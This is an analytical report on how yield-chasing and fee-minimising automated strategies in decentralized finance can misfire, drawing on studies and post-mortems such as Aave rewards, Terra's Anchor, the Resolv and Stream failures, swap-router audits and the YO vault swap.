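Automated services can respond to a new reward within days. Park and Stinner (2024), in *Phantom Liquidity in Decentralized Lending*, studied data up to early 2023 from Aave and Compound, the two largest lending protocols on Ethereum. Both had paid depositors and borrowers rewards in their own tokens. When Aave introduced its rewards in April 2021, accounts that Park and Stinner call "yield-seekers" increased their deposits from $39 million to $1.22 billion within ten days, and their share of Aave's deposits rose from 0.2% to 30%. When Aave later cut the rewards, these accounts withdrew 18% of their deposits.

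The yield-seekers include the ten largest yield aggregators, which are yield agents that pool users' money, and any other account that deposited stablecoins and borrowed stablecoins against them. Some of these other accounts may belong to people acting without an agent. Many yield-seekers borrowed the same asset they had deposited, which usually makes no sense but can be profitable when depositing and borrowing both earn rewards.

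Suppose depositors earn 3%, borrowers pay 4%, and each side also receives a 2% reward. Someone who deposits $1,000 earns $50 a year. If they borrow back $700 and deposit that too, they earn 5% on $1,700 and pay a net 2% on $700, for a total of $71 a year. Nobody else can borrow the extra $700. Park and Stinner call such deposits phantom liquidity and estimate that they made up as much as 25% of the total.

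Lending platforms often cite total deposits as a sign of success, and here they had paid people to inflate that figure. The aggregators' own users may have done well, because they could sell the rewards. Park and Stinner calculated what interest rates would have been without the yield-seekers. They estimated that the yield-seekers' activity reduced the interest earned by other depositors by $602 million and the interest paid by other borrowers by $649 million, a net gain of $47 million for everyone else.

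The direction of this effect is less certain than the dollar figures suggest. Park and Stinner prove that a user raises a pool's utilisation if their share of its loans exceeds their share of its deposits. On average, yield-seekers accounted for 31% of loans and only 18% of deposits, which suggests that they raised utilisation and therefore interest rates. In the paper's detailed calculation, however, they lowered both. The two results can be compatible because shares differ between pools and over time, but the gain of $47 million is a small difference between two large estimates.

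### Adding a risk limit

A user who worries about risk might tell an agent to find the highest yield among investments with a given safety rating. American insurance companies have long worked under a similar rule. Regulators require them to hold more of their own capital against bonds with worse credit ratings: 30 cents for every $100 in bonds rated A or better, 96 cents for bonds rated BBB, and $16.96 for bonds rated CCC. Within a rating category, an insurer can choose a riskier bond without holding more capital. As long as the bond does not default, the insurer records in its accounts the yield at which it bought it.

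*Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2012) uses quarterly records of the bonds held by insurers, mutual funds and pension funds between 2004 and 2010. Insurers preferred safer rating categories overall, but within those categories they favoured riskier bonds. Among corporate bonds rated BBB or better and issued before the financial crisis, insurers held 63% of the three groups' combined holdings in the lowest-yielding quartile and 86% in the highest. The pattern remained after adjusting for the detailed rating, the size of the issue and the bond's sensitivity to interest rates. It disappeared in the second half of 2007 and returned in the second half of 2009.

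The higher-yielding bonds that insurers favoured earned no more than the others, and their monthly returns varied almost twice as much (a standard deviation of 1.57 percentage points against 0.86). They also tended to fall when the stock market fell. In the crisis, insurers whose bonds had offered higher yields lost more of their own stock-market value. An extra 0.18 percentage points of yield went with an extra loss of about 15%, though Becker and Ivashina note that these firms may also have taken more risk elsewhere.

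Becker and Ivashina think that managers' incentives partly explain why insurers took this risk, because insurers with large shareholders, who can monitor managers closely, took less of it. Insurers with little spare capital took more. The insurers' owners might also have wanted the risk and seen the capital rules as an obstacle.

A risk limit therefore protects a user only from the risks it measures. An agent that maximises yield among pools rated "low risk" will tend to pick those whose risk the rating understates most. The insurers' rule still helped, because it kept most of their money out of the worst categories.

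### Headline rates by design

Sellers of investments can also design a product around the figure that buyers compare. In *Catering to investors through product complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2016) examined 53,541 structured products that European banks sold to households between 2002 and 2010. These products pay out according to a formula, usually tied to share prices, and their headline rate is the yearly return in the best case.

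In 2009, Commerzbank sold a product with its 6.2% rate in the name. Buyers received 6.2% a year and would get all their money back unless a European share index ended more than 30% below its starting level, in which case they would bear the index's entire fall.

Célérier and Vallée wrote a program to count the features, such as caps and conditions, in a description of each product's formula. Headline rates were about 0.29 percentage points higher for each extra feature. For 141 products, they also compared the selling price with what it would cost a bank to reproduce the payout. Banks charged an average of 0.76% a year more than this cost, on top of any disclosed fees, and this markup was about 0.34 points higher for each extra feature. Among 5,841 products whose final payout they knew, yearly returns were about 0.40 points lower for each extra feature.

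The average headline rate was 8.2%, and the average realised return was 2% a year. These averages come from different sets of products, so the 6.2-point gap does not measure how far returns fell short of the headline. A better test compares individual products, and those with higher headline rates did not eventually pay more. Célérier and Vallée's estimate of this relationship is slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. Even at the top of its 95% confidence range, an extra percentage point of headline rate would have added less than a tenth of a point to the realised return. An agent that ranked these products by headline rate would have learned almost nothing about which would pay best.

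Banks relied on headline rates most when ordinary savings earned little interest. For each percentage point that market interest rates fell, headline rates fell by only about 0.36 points. Products on which buyers could lose their entire investment also became more common.

### Anchor's fixed rate

Anchor, a lending protocol on the Terra blockchain, paid depositors close to 20% a year on UST, Terra's stablecoin. Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023), in *Anatomy of a Run*, traced how it collapsed. Terra used the high rate to promote UST, and most newly issued UST went into Anchor. According to Liu and colleagues, borrowers paid 2% plus 42% times the pool's utilisation. At that rate, borrowers' interest alone could cover a 20% yield only if they held two-thirds of all deposits:

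⅔ × (2% + 42% × ⅔) = 20%

Borrowers did not borrow nearly enough to fund the yield. *The Reign of Terra*, an essay on the collapse, puts the yield's cost at more than $2 billion a year and says a reserve covered the shortfall. That reserve had almost run out by February 2022, when Terra's founder, Do Kwon, added $450 million. Depositors received the quoted APY until the end.

In May 2022, several large holders of UST began to withdraw, and others could see the withdrawals on the blockchain. Terra collapsed in three days, wiping out about $50 billion in market value. Liu and colleagues found that wealthier investors left first and lost much less than poorer ones. An agent that checked only the APY would have had no reason to leave. An agent that also watched withdrawals might have got out early, but if many agents had done so, the run would have been faster.

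### The missing record for AI yield agents

There is far less evidence about AI agents that manage savings. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) identified 1,035 crypto projects that present themselves as using AI for investment and examined ten in detail. Two, Axal and Giza, are yield agents. In November 2025, Giza had 30,000 agents managing $6,888,486, or about $230 each. At that balance, an extra 1.5 percentage points of yield is worth $3.45 a year.

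Yu and colleagues could not audit what Giza's or Axal's users earned because each user's agent works through that user's own wallet, so there is no single public account to examine. Even when a project publishes its agent's address, the blockchain records the trades but not whether a program or a person decided on them. The developers Yu and colleagues interviewed said that agents capable of advanced trading on their own were rare.

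The paper's best-known figures come from 11 projects, mostly trading agents, that had each issued a token. Yu and colleagues calculated that by February 2026, 925,323 wallets that bought these tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million, while the projects' own funds were up $34.3 million. People who buy such a token are mainly betting on its price and have no dependable claim on the money the agent manages, whereas users of a yield agent deposit their own savings and can withdraw them. The figures are therefore not evidence of whether yield agents make or lose money for their users.

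The paper is inconsistent about the peak of token holders' combined gains, giving $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another. Yu and Sui work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works for Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. Both companies could benefit if crypto agents became popular. Most of the findings are unflattering to the industry, so these affiliations are less a reason to question the findings than to question the paper's interpretation of them as the problems of a young market.

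None of these studies reports audited returns for users of an AI yield agent. The nearest substitute is the yields that Kitzler and Zarinehbaf Asadi reported for Yearn's and Cian's vaults, but these cover only two products over one year. Giza or Axal could allow an audit by publishing its agents' addresses, with its users' consent. Anyone could then calculate each user's return from their deposits and withdrawals and compare it with what the same money would have earned in one large pool.

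### Is a high yield fair pay for risk?

An economist could accept all these findings and still defend chasing yield. Investors demand a higher return for bearing more risk, so an agent that picks high yields may be collecting fair pay for risks that somebody has to take. Whether this defends a particular choice depends on how large the risk is and whether the user accepts it. In this invented example, an insured account pays 4%, and two pools each quote 8% but have different chances of losing everything within a year:

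| Investment | Quoted yield | Chance of total loss | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured account | 4% | None | 4.0% |
| Pool D | 8% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Pool E | 8% | 5% | 2.6% |

Pool D's yield compensates depositors for the risk, so an agent might reasonably put some of a long-term saver's money there. But a user who needs a house deposit next year and accepts at most a 1% chance of losing it would still refuse pool D. Pool E is a bad deal for both of them because, after expected losses, it returns less than the insured account. This is true of any pool yielding 8% if its chance of total loss is above 3.7%. An agent that sorts by APY ranks the two pools equally.

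Return data can help distinguish pool D from pool E if they include enough losses. The PancakeSwap data partly support the economist. Farming as a whole earned twice as much as holding the tokens, and nearly twice as much per unit of volatility. Once costs are included, the farms with the highest yields look more like pool E, but 17 months is a short test. The evidence from the insurers' bonds is ambiguous. They carried more risk for no more return, but the difference in average returns was too uncertain to show whether the bonds paid too little for the extra risk.

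Banks' structured products are the clearest case of investors being paid too little for risk, because Célérier and Vallée measured the markup on the day of sale. A buyer who overpays by about 3.8% over five years gets a worse deal than the market offers, whatever share prices do next. Some of the markup may be a reasonable charge for packaging and selling the product, and the sample was small, covering 141 of more than 50,000 products.

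Researchers cannot tell from returns whether users would have refused a risk, because that depends on what the users wanted the money for. The Yieldwatch experiment provides the closest evidence. Investors who could see their impermanent losses put less weight on yield, so some of them had probably been taking risks they would not have chosen knowingly. They might also have realised that the yield did not cover the losses, and the experiment cannot separate the two reasons. To judge whether a yield agent took risks its user would have refused, a researcher would need the user's instructions as well as the transactions.

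Even Terra's collapse does not by itself show that Anchor's rate was too low for the risk. A 20% yield beats an insured 4% on average if the chance of losing everything within a year is below about 13%, and we cannot tell from one collapse whether the chance was higher. But depositors could have known before May 2022 that borrowers were not paying for their yield, and that the yield would last only as long as somebody kept refilling the reserve.

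## How automated vaults fared when Resolv and Stream Finance failed

When the stablecoin issuer Resolv failed on 22 March 2026, more than $6 million of vault depositors' money entered lending markets after the collateral there had collapsed, whereas Anchor's depositors lost money they had put in before the run began. Borrowers were draining the lending markets, which pushed up interest rates there. The programs involved followed fixed rules and did not use language models. Analysts disagree about whether those programs sent the money in or outsiders forced it in.

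### The collapse on 22 March

Resolv backed its stablecoin, USR, with ether and bitcoin, and used trades that offset changes in their prices. It also issued wstUSR, a form of USR that collects yield and so is normally worth more than a dollar, and RLP, which pays more but takes Resolv's losses first. OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026) puts the supply of USR before the attack at about 102 million.

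An attacker with a stolen signing key created about 80 million of Resolv's USR stablecoins in return for deposits of at most $300,000. According to Pellicer's *The Resolv Hack*, the attacker created the first batch at 02:21 UTC, and USR's price hit its low of 2.5 cents on one exchange at 02:38. The attacker left with ether worth roughly $24 million. Resolv took about three hours to halt its contracts, partly because halting them required four signatures, while creating USR required only one.

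Several lending protocols accepted Resolv's tokens as collateral, and some of their oracles kept valuing USR at a dollar. Omer Goldberg, founder of the risk management firm Chaos Labs, said the oracle valued wstUSR at $1.13 when it was trading near $0.63, according to BingX's *DeFi's hardcoded-oracle failure strikes again*. The main wstUSR market, on Morpho, let people borrow up to 91.5% of the oracle's valuation, according to *Resolv USR Exploit* (2026), an anonymous analysis. At those prices, 1,000 wstUSR cost $630 and supported a loan of $1,034, so borrowers had no financial reason to repay.

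A fast response could still limit losses. *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) describes how another lender, Inverse Finance, paused its wstUSR market within 15 minutes. Borrowers there owed about $10 million, and liquidators, who repay loans in exchange for the collateral, closed the positions with a shortfall of only about $340,000.

### Why the failed markets looked attractive

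On Morpho, borrowers took all the available cash. With utilisation at 100%, the interest rate jumped and kept climbing. Robdog, who is connected with Cork Protocol, a seller of protection against this kind of failure, says that the rate model then signalled "high yield" and automated vaults poured money in. On the Arbitrum blockchain, the lending protocol Fluid had also accepted wstUSR. *ATM Council Updates*, a report to Arbitrum's governing body, records that the rates Fluid paid to stablecoin depositors briefly rose above 30%, then returned to around 10%.

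Chaos Labs' *DeFi’s Contagion Loop* names three things that an automated allocator typically looks at: utilisation, differences in yield, and limits that the curator approved in advance. A healthy market with a rush of borrowers can give the same readings as the main Resolv market did:

| Reading | Healthy rush of borrowers | Main Resolv market |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 100% | 100% |
| Yield | High and rising | High and rising |
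| Within the approved limits | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle price of the collateral | $1.13 | $1.13 |
| Price on exchanges | $1.13 | About $0.63 |

An allocator that uses only the first three rows cannot tell the markets apart, and adding the oracle price would not help. It needs a price from outside the lending market.

The usual check on chasing a high rate also failed. Suppose people have borrowed all $5,000 in a market, and a vault deposits $1 million. In a healthy market, utilisation drops to 0.5%, the rate collapses, and programs have no reason to add more. In the Resolv market, people with cheap collateral could borrow the new money at once, which returned utilisation to 100% and made the market look as short of cash as before.

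This resembles the "change in regime" that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. High utilisation usually comes from borrowers who expect to repay, but after 02:38 it came largely from borrowers who did not, so past experience of busy markets did not apply.

Some of the missing information was easy to get. Exchange prices were public, and the ratings firm Credora had already given USR a junk rating, as DL News' *Resolv’s $23m hack highlights DeFi risk management struggle* reports. But experts disagreed. Resolv's risk manager, Steakhouse Financial, praised Resolv's "institutional-grade rigor" in an assessment published five days before the attack, according to OAK Research. c4lvin notes that the same assessment discussed the type of attack that followed. An agent told to consult experts would have had to decide which to believe, which would have required much more judgement than comparing two prices.

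### How the money got in

Morpho vaults can use a contract called the Public Allocator, which moves a vault's idle money to a market where borrowers want it. Chaos Labs says that curators' automated allocation sent more than $6 million into the affected markets after the attack, and that the main wstUSR market had held less than $5,000 in deposits before the attack. Most of it came from vaults run by Gauntlet. c4lvin adds that Gauntlet's automated deposits began at 02:41 and that for about 90 minutes people borrowed the money as soon as it arrived.

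Chaos Labs competes with Gauntlet, which helps institutions and crypto firms allocate their digital assets (Weiss, 2026, *DeFi veteran Gauntlet raises $125 million from Japanese financial giant SBI Holdings*), and the Chaos Labs essay also promotes the firm's own automated monitoring. c4lvin's timeline comes from Goldberg, so it is not independent confirmation. The size of Gauntlet's loss has more support. OAK Research attributes 96% of $6.2 million in bad debt to Gauntlet, and Pellicer puts the loss in Gauntlet's USDC Core vault at about $6 million. Gauntlet said that its exposure was limited and was in several high-yield vaults. According to BingX, D2 Finance disputed this with blockchain data showing $4.95 million from the Core vault in a single market.

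OAK Research also blamed the Public Allocator at first, but on 24 March it published a correction, crediting help from 9Summits, a curator that had lost money. According to the correction, curators had responded to the attack by setting their vaults' limits on USR markets to zero, but outsiders got round those limits. Morpho lets anyone deposit on someone else's behalf, so an outsider could put money into a failed market in a vault's name. The deposit gave borrowers more cash to take, and the outsider could recover the cost of the deposit at the expense of the vault's other depositors.

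Morpho's *Security Considerations for Vault Curators* confirms that its first-generation vaults have this weakness. The guide warns that a limit of zero offers no protection, because limits apply only to the vault's own decisions. A curator has to remove the failed market from the vault. The anonymous analysis says Re7 Labs, another curator, also reported forced deposits to Morpho that day.

OAK Research did not revise the rest of its article to match. It still attributes the $6.2 million to the Public Allocator in a later passage, and in the conclusion it still blames automated systems for supplying funds to the collapsing markets for hours.

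Both explanations may be right, for different vaults. 9Summits dates its forced deposits to 12:33 UTC, ten hours after the collapse. The deposits left its vault with $41,000 of bad debt, under 1% of the total. 9Summits had intervened at around 03:00, so c4lvin's statement that it "continued supplying for approximately 10 hours" looks like a misreading of those forced deposits.

Automated allocation is the more likely cause of Gauntlet's much larger loss. The reported deposits began 20 minutes after the attack, and Pellicer still blamed the Public Allocator in an article published after OAK Research's correction. Neither point is conclusive, because the timing comes from a competitor and Pellicer cites no individual transactions. The blockchain records which account made each deposit and how, so a complete list of deposits into the main market, sorted by account and method, would settle the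 question.

### What the companies have said

Resolv's official post-mortem, as summarised in Rekt News' *RESOLV LABS* (2026), traces the stolen key to a breach that began at an outside project where a contractor had previously worked. This explains where the unbacked USR came from, but not why vaults lent against it.

Neither Morpho nor Gauntlet appears to have published a post-mortem of the deposits. DL News' *Resolv Labs stablecoin plummets 80% as exploiter mints millions* reports public statements by Morpho's co-founders. Merlin Egalite said that Morpho's contracts had no vulnerability and were working as intended. Paul Frambot said that the attack affected roughly 15 vaults with more than $10,000 in them, and that curators had responded quickly. EtherWorld's *Resolv Moves to Recovery Mode After Exploit Fallout* reports that Gauntlet's statement of 31 March covered the markets it had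 removed from its vaults and its efforts to recover the money.

### Was this Goodhart's law?

Robdog's account fits Goodhart's law best. In it, vault programs deposited money because the rate was high, but the rate was high because the loans were bad.

The Public Allocator is a less obvious case. c4lvin explains that anyone can call it, and that it moves money only within limits the curator has set. On that description, it supplies whichever approved market the caller names rather than ranking markets by APY, and the caller might be the person who wants to borrow. So the proxy that failed was the curator's approval, which stood in for "safe to lend to" and was out of date within 17 minutes. Yield matters at an earlier step, because curators enable the contract partly to earn more for depositors.

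Forced deposits are not a case of Goodhart's law, because the vault's program did not choose them. They exploited a weakness in how the vaults work, and would have harmed even a vault whose curator had no interest in yield, as long as the failed market was still on its list. The larger their share of the loss, the less we can learn from the episode about yield-seeking agents.

c4lvin separates the causes in another useful way, calling the fixed oracle a necessary condition and the Public Allocator a multiplier. If the oracle had followed the market, borrowers could have taken only what their collateral justified, and extra cash would have done little harm. If the oracle had stayed wrong but no new money had arrived, lenders in the main market would have lost less than $5,000. The anonymous analysis found about $6.2 million in that market afterwards, all of it on loan.

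It is also unclear why Gauntlet lost so much more than other curators with access to the same contract. c4lvin suggests Gauntlet might have set higher limits, managed more money or reacted more slowly. Robdog says curators began changing their limits within 12 minutes, but that automated deposits outpaced them.

### kpk's exit program

kpk, another Morpho curator, had a program that responded to price. Hypernative's *When the Resolv Exploit Hit, kpk's Depositors Lost Nothing* (2026) explains how it worked. A monitor noticed RLP's price falling within minutes of the first unauthorised USR. The alert triggered kpk's "exit agent", which set the limit for the affected market to zero and so blocked new allocations. kpk had also configured the vault in advance to withdraw whenever cash became available. When a borrower repaid, the vault recovered its money in the same block, the batch of transactions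 that the blockchain processes together.

The exit agent followed a fixed rule without assessing Resolv. Hypernative supplied the monitoring, so its article is partly an advertisement. DL News' *Onchain asset manager kpk declares ‘zero loss to depositors’* also reports that depositors lost nothing, but its source is kpk. On Monday, the day after the attack, Chaos Labs listed about $222,000 of exposure for one of kpk's vaults. That is compatible with kpk's claim, because the vault could have recovered the money by Wednesday, when kpk made its statement.

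kpk was also lending against better collateral than Gauntlet. Its exposure was to RLP, which lost less of its value than USR. In the largest RLP market on Ethereum, the anonymous analysis found $13.3 million of collateral behind $2.4 million of loans. Even at $0.52, the lowest RLP price that Robdog reports, the collateral would have been worth about $8.4 million. Borrowers there had every reason to repay. In the main wstUSR market, the same program would have stopped new lending but might never have recovered the old loans. It would not necessarily have stopped forced deposits either, since 9Summits intervened early and still lost $41,000.

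kpk's decision on Fluid is more directly comparable with what an APY-maximising agent would have done. kpk managed about $1 million for Arbitrum's governing body in the Fluid pools whose rates passed 30%. An agent that ranked pools by APY would have wanted to add money. kpk withdrew all of it, without a loss.

Fluid arranged a short-term loan to cover its bad debt and promised to compensate users, so a depositor who stayed might have earned the high rate and lost nothing. But on the day of the attack, depositors deciding whether to leave didn't know whether Fluid would cover the losses.

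### Who paid for the losses

In June 2026, Gauntlet opened a 4.37 million USDC payout to compensate some vault depositors, and Re7 Labs opened a compensation pool of 223,000 USDC, according to The Defiant's *Re7 Labs Opens $223K USDC Compensation Pool for USR Exploit Victims*. Gauntlet's payout equals about 72% of the $6.05 million that Chaos Labs had listed for Gauntlet's two main vaults, though the two figures may not cover the same depositors.

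These payments reduce users' losses but don't make the original loans any sounder, and depositors had no general right to them. Yurov, in *Where DeFi Curator Risk Management Breaks*, points out that curators post no bond and contribute to no compulsory insurance fund, so they can choose whether to cover a loss. Rescues can also move the cost to someone else. In May, Fluid's team dealt with bad debts from the Resolv collapse by drawing on a credit line that token holders had approved for a different product. DeFiprime's *Fluid's $8.2M Bad-Debt Cleanup, and the Governance Fight It Triggered* covers the dispute that followed.

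Some users could not see their loss in the vault's share price. A bad debt can lower the share price in version 1.0 of Morpho's vaults, but in version 1.1 the share price cannot fall. Gauntlet's affected vaults included both versions. Suppose a version 1.1 vault has $100 million in deposits, and $4 million of that is in loans that nobody will repay. Depositors who leave early get the full price for their shares, and the holders of the last $4 million get nothing. Morpho compares this to a bank run. A yield agent that calculates APY from changes in the share price would not detect the loss, and might move a new user's money into the vault while better-informed depositors were leaving.

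### Stream Finance's hidden losses

Stream Finance, another yield protocol, disclosed a loss of about $93 million in November 2025. c4lvin says an outside fund manager had misappropriated assets. Stream's stablecoin, xUSD, collapsed. A curator had routed USDC deposits into loans backed by xUSD, and the oracle failed to update. BingX estimates that between $285 million and $700 million was at risk across three lending protocols. Such a wide range suggests that outsiders knew little about who had lent to whom.

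Chaos Labs contrasts the two failures. Anyone who checked the price of USR could see Resolv's problem, but Stream's risk was "opaque by design". Before the disclosure, an allocator could have checked every public number about Stream and still not known that the money was missing. A rule like kpk's could have reacted only once the price began to fall. Before then, the useful protection would have been to refuse to lend against assets that outsiders could not inspect, which usually means accepting a lower APY.

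The contrast holds only before the disclosure. After xUSD's price fell, Stream's lenders had the same problem as Resolv's, a gap between the oracle price and the market price that a program could have checked for.

The damage also reached depositors who had never chosen Stream. Elixir shut down its stablecoin, deUSD, after Stream failed. Threshold Network's *Elixir deUSD Morpho Vault Incident Postmortem November 2025* (2025) reports that an Ethereum vault run by the curator MEV Capital realised bad debt of 3.6% when it removed a market that lent against a deUSD token. At a net yield of 5%, depositors would need nearly nine months to earn that back. MEV Capital's vault on Arbitrum, which had lent against xUSD, lost about $600,000 of its remaining $5 million, or 12%.

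A more cautious vault could get through the same month unharmed. Gauntlet reports that its USDC Prime vault on Ethereum had no bad debt during the November stress and that, on average, depositors could have withdrawn 53% of its funds immediately. Keeping that reserve lowers a vault's APY, so a ranking by APY penalises the vault for it and gives no credit for the protection it provides.

Stream's depositors faced a second possible loss four months later, when Resolv failed. Stream held about 13.6 million RLP tokens at the time, a net exposure of roughly $17 million at the pre-attack price.

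### What a handful of failures can establish

Resolv's failure showed that a lending market can display a high rate because its loans have gone bad, and that new deposits can then enlarge the loss. One well-documented case is enough to establish that this can happen, though the share of the loss due to automated allocation is still disputed.

These cases don't show how often automated vaults lend into failing markets. BingX counts at least four episodes in 14 months in which a lending market kept valuing a fallen stablecoin at a dollar. Yurov calls automated deposits into distressed markets the most expensive way for a curator to fail. But people don't write post-mortems when a vault lends to a busy market, earns a good rate for a week and gets its money back. The companies that write about failures often sell a remedy, which gives them a reason to choose dramatic examples.

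Whether the allocators' rule is a bad one depends on how often a drained market has worthless collateral. Suppose a vault puts $6 million into a market each time borrowers drain it, and normally earns an extra 10 percentage points of annual yield for a week. Each success adds about $11,500, so losing the whole $6 million once would wipe out the gains from about 520 successes. The rule makes money on average only if fewer than about one drained market in 520 has worthless collateral.

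A researcher could estimate that share from public records by examining every time a Morpho market reached full utilisation, including the uneventful ones. For each, the researcher would check whether vaults added money, whether the vaults' own programs sent it, and how much of it the vaults could later withdraw.

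## When saving fees costs more than the fees

Some users ask an agent to keep fees low, either alongside a high yield or instead of one. Fees are an attractive target because the agent can see them before trading and the user is certain to pay them. But like APY, they are only a proxy for what the user cares about, which is how much money is left afterwards. A route with a low fee can still cost a lot in other ways.

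The total cost of a trade includes explicit fees, such as network fees, exchange fees and commissions, and part of the spread, the gap between the prices at which other people will buy and sell. A large trade also pushes the price against the trader, which is called price impact. If the agent waits, the price may move before it trades (delay), and the investor may miss interest the money could have earned elsewhere (forgone return). Some routes also carry an added risk of losing the money, and the average cost of that risk is the amount at stake times the chance of losing it.

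### Measuring against a paper portfolio

Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave a name to a measure that captures most of these costs at once. It compares the real result with that of an imaginary "paper" portfolio, which makes every trade in full, at no cost, at the price that held when the investor decided to trade. For a completed sale of *N* units at a decision price of *P*,

shortfall = (*N* × *P* − cash received after all fees) / (*N* × *P*)

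Suppose an agent decides to sell 20 ether when the price is $2,500. The paper portfolio, which sells everything at that price without fees, receives $50,000. The agent sells half and gets $24,900 after fees. It waits for a better price on the rest, but ether falls to $2,400. The agent is $100 short on the first half and $1,000 short on the unsold half, for a total shortfall of $1,100, or 2.2%. A record of fees would include at most $100 of that.

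*Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) compares the paper portfolio of Value Line, an investment newsletter, with Value Line's own fund, which made the same trades. From 1979 to 1991, the paper portfolio returned 26.2% a year and the fund returned 16.1%. Over 12 years at those rates, $10,000 grows to about $163,000 on paper and $60,000 in the fund. The fund traded slightly after publication so that subscribers could go first, and their buying may have raised the prices the fund paid.

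The measure has limits. Leinweber points out that nobody can observe the true cost of a trade, because that would require knowing what the price would have been without it. Luck also affects any single result. If ether falls 1% while the agent is trading, the shortfall on $50,000 rises by $500, whichever route the agent chose. If a risky route happens to work, the shortfall doesn't reflect the risk.

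### Three routes for the same sale

In this invented example, the agent must sell all $50,000 of ether for a stablecoin and can choose between three routes.

The first route is a small pool with a 0.05% fee. It holds $2 million of each token and sets its price by keeping the product of the two balances constant. Under that rule, a trader who sells an amount *q* into a pool holding *X* of each token loses a fraction *q* / (*X* + *q*) to price impact, which is about 2.4% here. The second route is a pool with a 0.30% fee and $40 million of each token, so the price impact is about 0.1%. A trade through either pool also costs $2 in network fees.

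The third route is a new service that finds buyers over two days for a fee of 0.1%. The seller loses $10 to the spread and two days' interest at 5%, and there is a 0.4% chance that the service loses the money. The example assumes that ether's price changes over the two days average out to zero.

| Route | Explicit fees | Spread and price impact | Forgone interest | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
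| Small pool | $27 | $1,218 | $0 | $0 | $1,245 |
| New service | $50 | $10 | $14 | $200 | $274 |
| Large pool | $152 | $62 | $0 | $0 | $214 |

An agent that minimises fees picks the small pool. It saves $125 in fees compared with the large pool but loses $1,156 more in price impact. A user who accepts at most a 0.1% chance of losing the money would also refuse the new service, even if it were free.

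Which pool is cheaper depends on the size of the trade. A $500 sale costs about $2.37 in the small pool, which has the lower fee, and $3.51 in the large one. The two pools cost the same at about $5,300. A developer who tested a fee-minimising agent only on trades smaller than that would therefore see it choose the cheaper pool every time.

The agent could do slightly better still by sending about $4,800 of the $50,000 to the small pool and the rest to the large one. This costs $204 in total, including $2 in extra network fees for using a second pool. If those extra fees were $15, splitting would no longer be worthwhile.

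### What swap routers lose in practice

Programs called routers make this kind of choice for real trades. Xi and Moallemi (2026), in *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers*, audited 2.98 million swaps between ether and USDC on Ethereum, worth $120 billion. They calculated the best split of each trade among four pools, counting the network fee for each pool used, and compared it with what the trader did.

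The average shortfall was 2.02 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about $2 on a $10,000 trade, for a total of $24.2 million. When Xi and Moallemi left out network fees, the total was $21.4 million. Of this, $6.6 million came from dividing the money badly among the pools that traders did use, and about $14.8 million came from ignoring other pools. Most trades used only one of the four pools. An agent trying to save network fees would tend to make the same mistake, since each extra pool adds to the fees.

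But the traders did not underspend on network fees overall. The shortfall is larger when fees are included, which implies that the actual routes spent more on them than the best routes would have. Paying more in network fees helps only if the better price gains more than the extra fee.

Timing mattered about as much as the choice of pools. When Xi and Moallemi chose routes using prices one block old, the average shortfall rose by 1.78 basis points. Other traders can also exploit the delay between sending a trade and its execution. In a "sandwich attack", someone sees a pending purchase, buys first to push up the price, and sells straight afterwards. Sandwiched trades had larger shortfalls. Comparing services by their fees would not reveal that these trades were concentrated among those sent publicly and were very rare on CoWSwap, a service that groups orders and settles them together.

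Most people lost very little. Small trades lost more in percentage terms, and a few extreme cases made up much of the total loss. The audit covers only direct swaps between two heavily traded tokens, so it provides little evidence about thinly traded ones.

A simulation of a learning agent gives weaker evidence. Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator*, trained a small neural network to complete an order using two pools whose fees changed in response to trading. The agent's reward was the negative of its implementation shortfall, which combined prices, pool fees and network costs. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the agent beat a carefully tuned rule by 13.3 basis points on average, or $13.30 on a $10,000 order. When the pools' fees were constant, there was no clear difference.

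The rule counted prices as well as fees, but it looked only one step ahead and used a rough allowance for the cost of waiting. Wang's result therefore supports planning ahead when fees react to trades, but it is not a direct test of minimising fees against minimising total cost. Neither Wang nor Xi and Moallemi tested an agent that ranks routes by fee alone. Such an agent would be easy to test on the audit's data by sending each past trade through the lowest-fee pool and calculating what the trader would have received.

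### The YO vault swap

On 12 January 2026, an automated program exchanged about $3.84 million of a vault's money for $112,036. The vault belonged to YO, a company that runs yield-seeking vaults and published a post-mortem of the trade (YO, 2026). The program, which YO calls the Harvester, was meant to collect the small rewards that the vault earned in various tokens and sell them for the vault's main asset. Its trades were normally less than $1,000.

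One of those reward tokens was stkGHO, a staked form of the dollar stablecoin GHO. The vault had also invested depositors' principal in stkGHO. When selling the rewards, the Harvester tried to sell the vault's whole stkGHO balance. It requested a quote from Odos, a service that finds routes through many pools, and accepted it. The vault received about 2.9 cents for each stkGHO.

The Harvester had a price check with a tolerance of 0.1%, which could rise to 0.5% if it had to retry. But the check only measured how far the price moved from the starting quote. If the quote is $112,000, a tolerance of 0.5% allows any result above $111,440. The Harvester never checked whether $112,000 was a sensible price for 3.84 million tokens worth about a dollar each. The trade could therefore stay within 0.5% of the quote even though the implementation shortfall was about 97%.

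YO had a separate program for large trades that checked the price impact and split orders into small pieces. YO had not given the Harvester the same protection because it was only supposed to handle small sums. Alqithami recommends treating the choice of route and the minimum acceptable output as security settings. Here the minimum was useless because it was based on the bad quote.

YO's monitoring detected the discrepancy after 48 minutes, and YO paused the vault about an hour later. The company covered the $3.7 million shortfall from its own funds that day, so depositors did not bear the loss. According to The Defiant's *YO Suffers $3.7M Loss Due to ‘Unintended’ Stablecoin Swap*, YO also asked the recipient of the money to return 90% of it. Security firms cited in the article, which predates the post-mortem, put the proceeds at about $122,000 and agree that nobody hacked the vault.

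An agent that compared routes by network fee would have ignored nearly all of the loss in this swap. The swap is not a case of Goodhart's law, though, because YO's account does not suggest that the Harvester was trying to minimise fees, or that anybody was optimising the figure it checked.

It also matters which fees the agent counts. Rekt's *Yo Protocol's Slippage Bomb* (2026), an anonymous article, reports that the trade passed through pools charging fees of 85–88%. If that is correct, much of the loss was a fee that the pools deducted and the quote already included. An agent that counted pool fees as well as network fees would have rejected the route.

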